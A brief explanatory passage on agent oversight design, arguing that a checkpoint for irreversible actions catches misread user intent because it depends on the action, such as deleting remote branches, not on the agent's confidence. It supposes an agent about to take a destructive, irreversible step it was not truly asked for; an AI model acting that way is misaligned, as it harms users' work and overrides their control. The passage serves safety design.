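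A checkpoint for irreversible actions can catch misread intent because it depends on what the action does, not on what the agent believes the user wanted. It would stop an agent about to delete remote branches even if the agent had no doubt about the request. But a misreading that leads only to reversible work might never reach a checkpoint.
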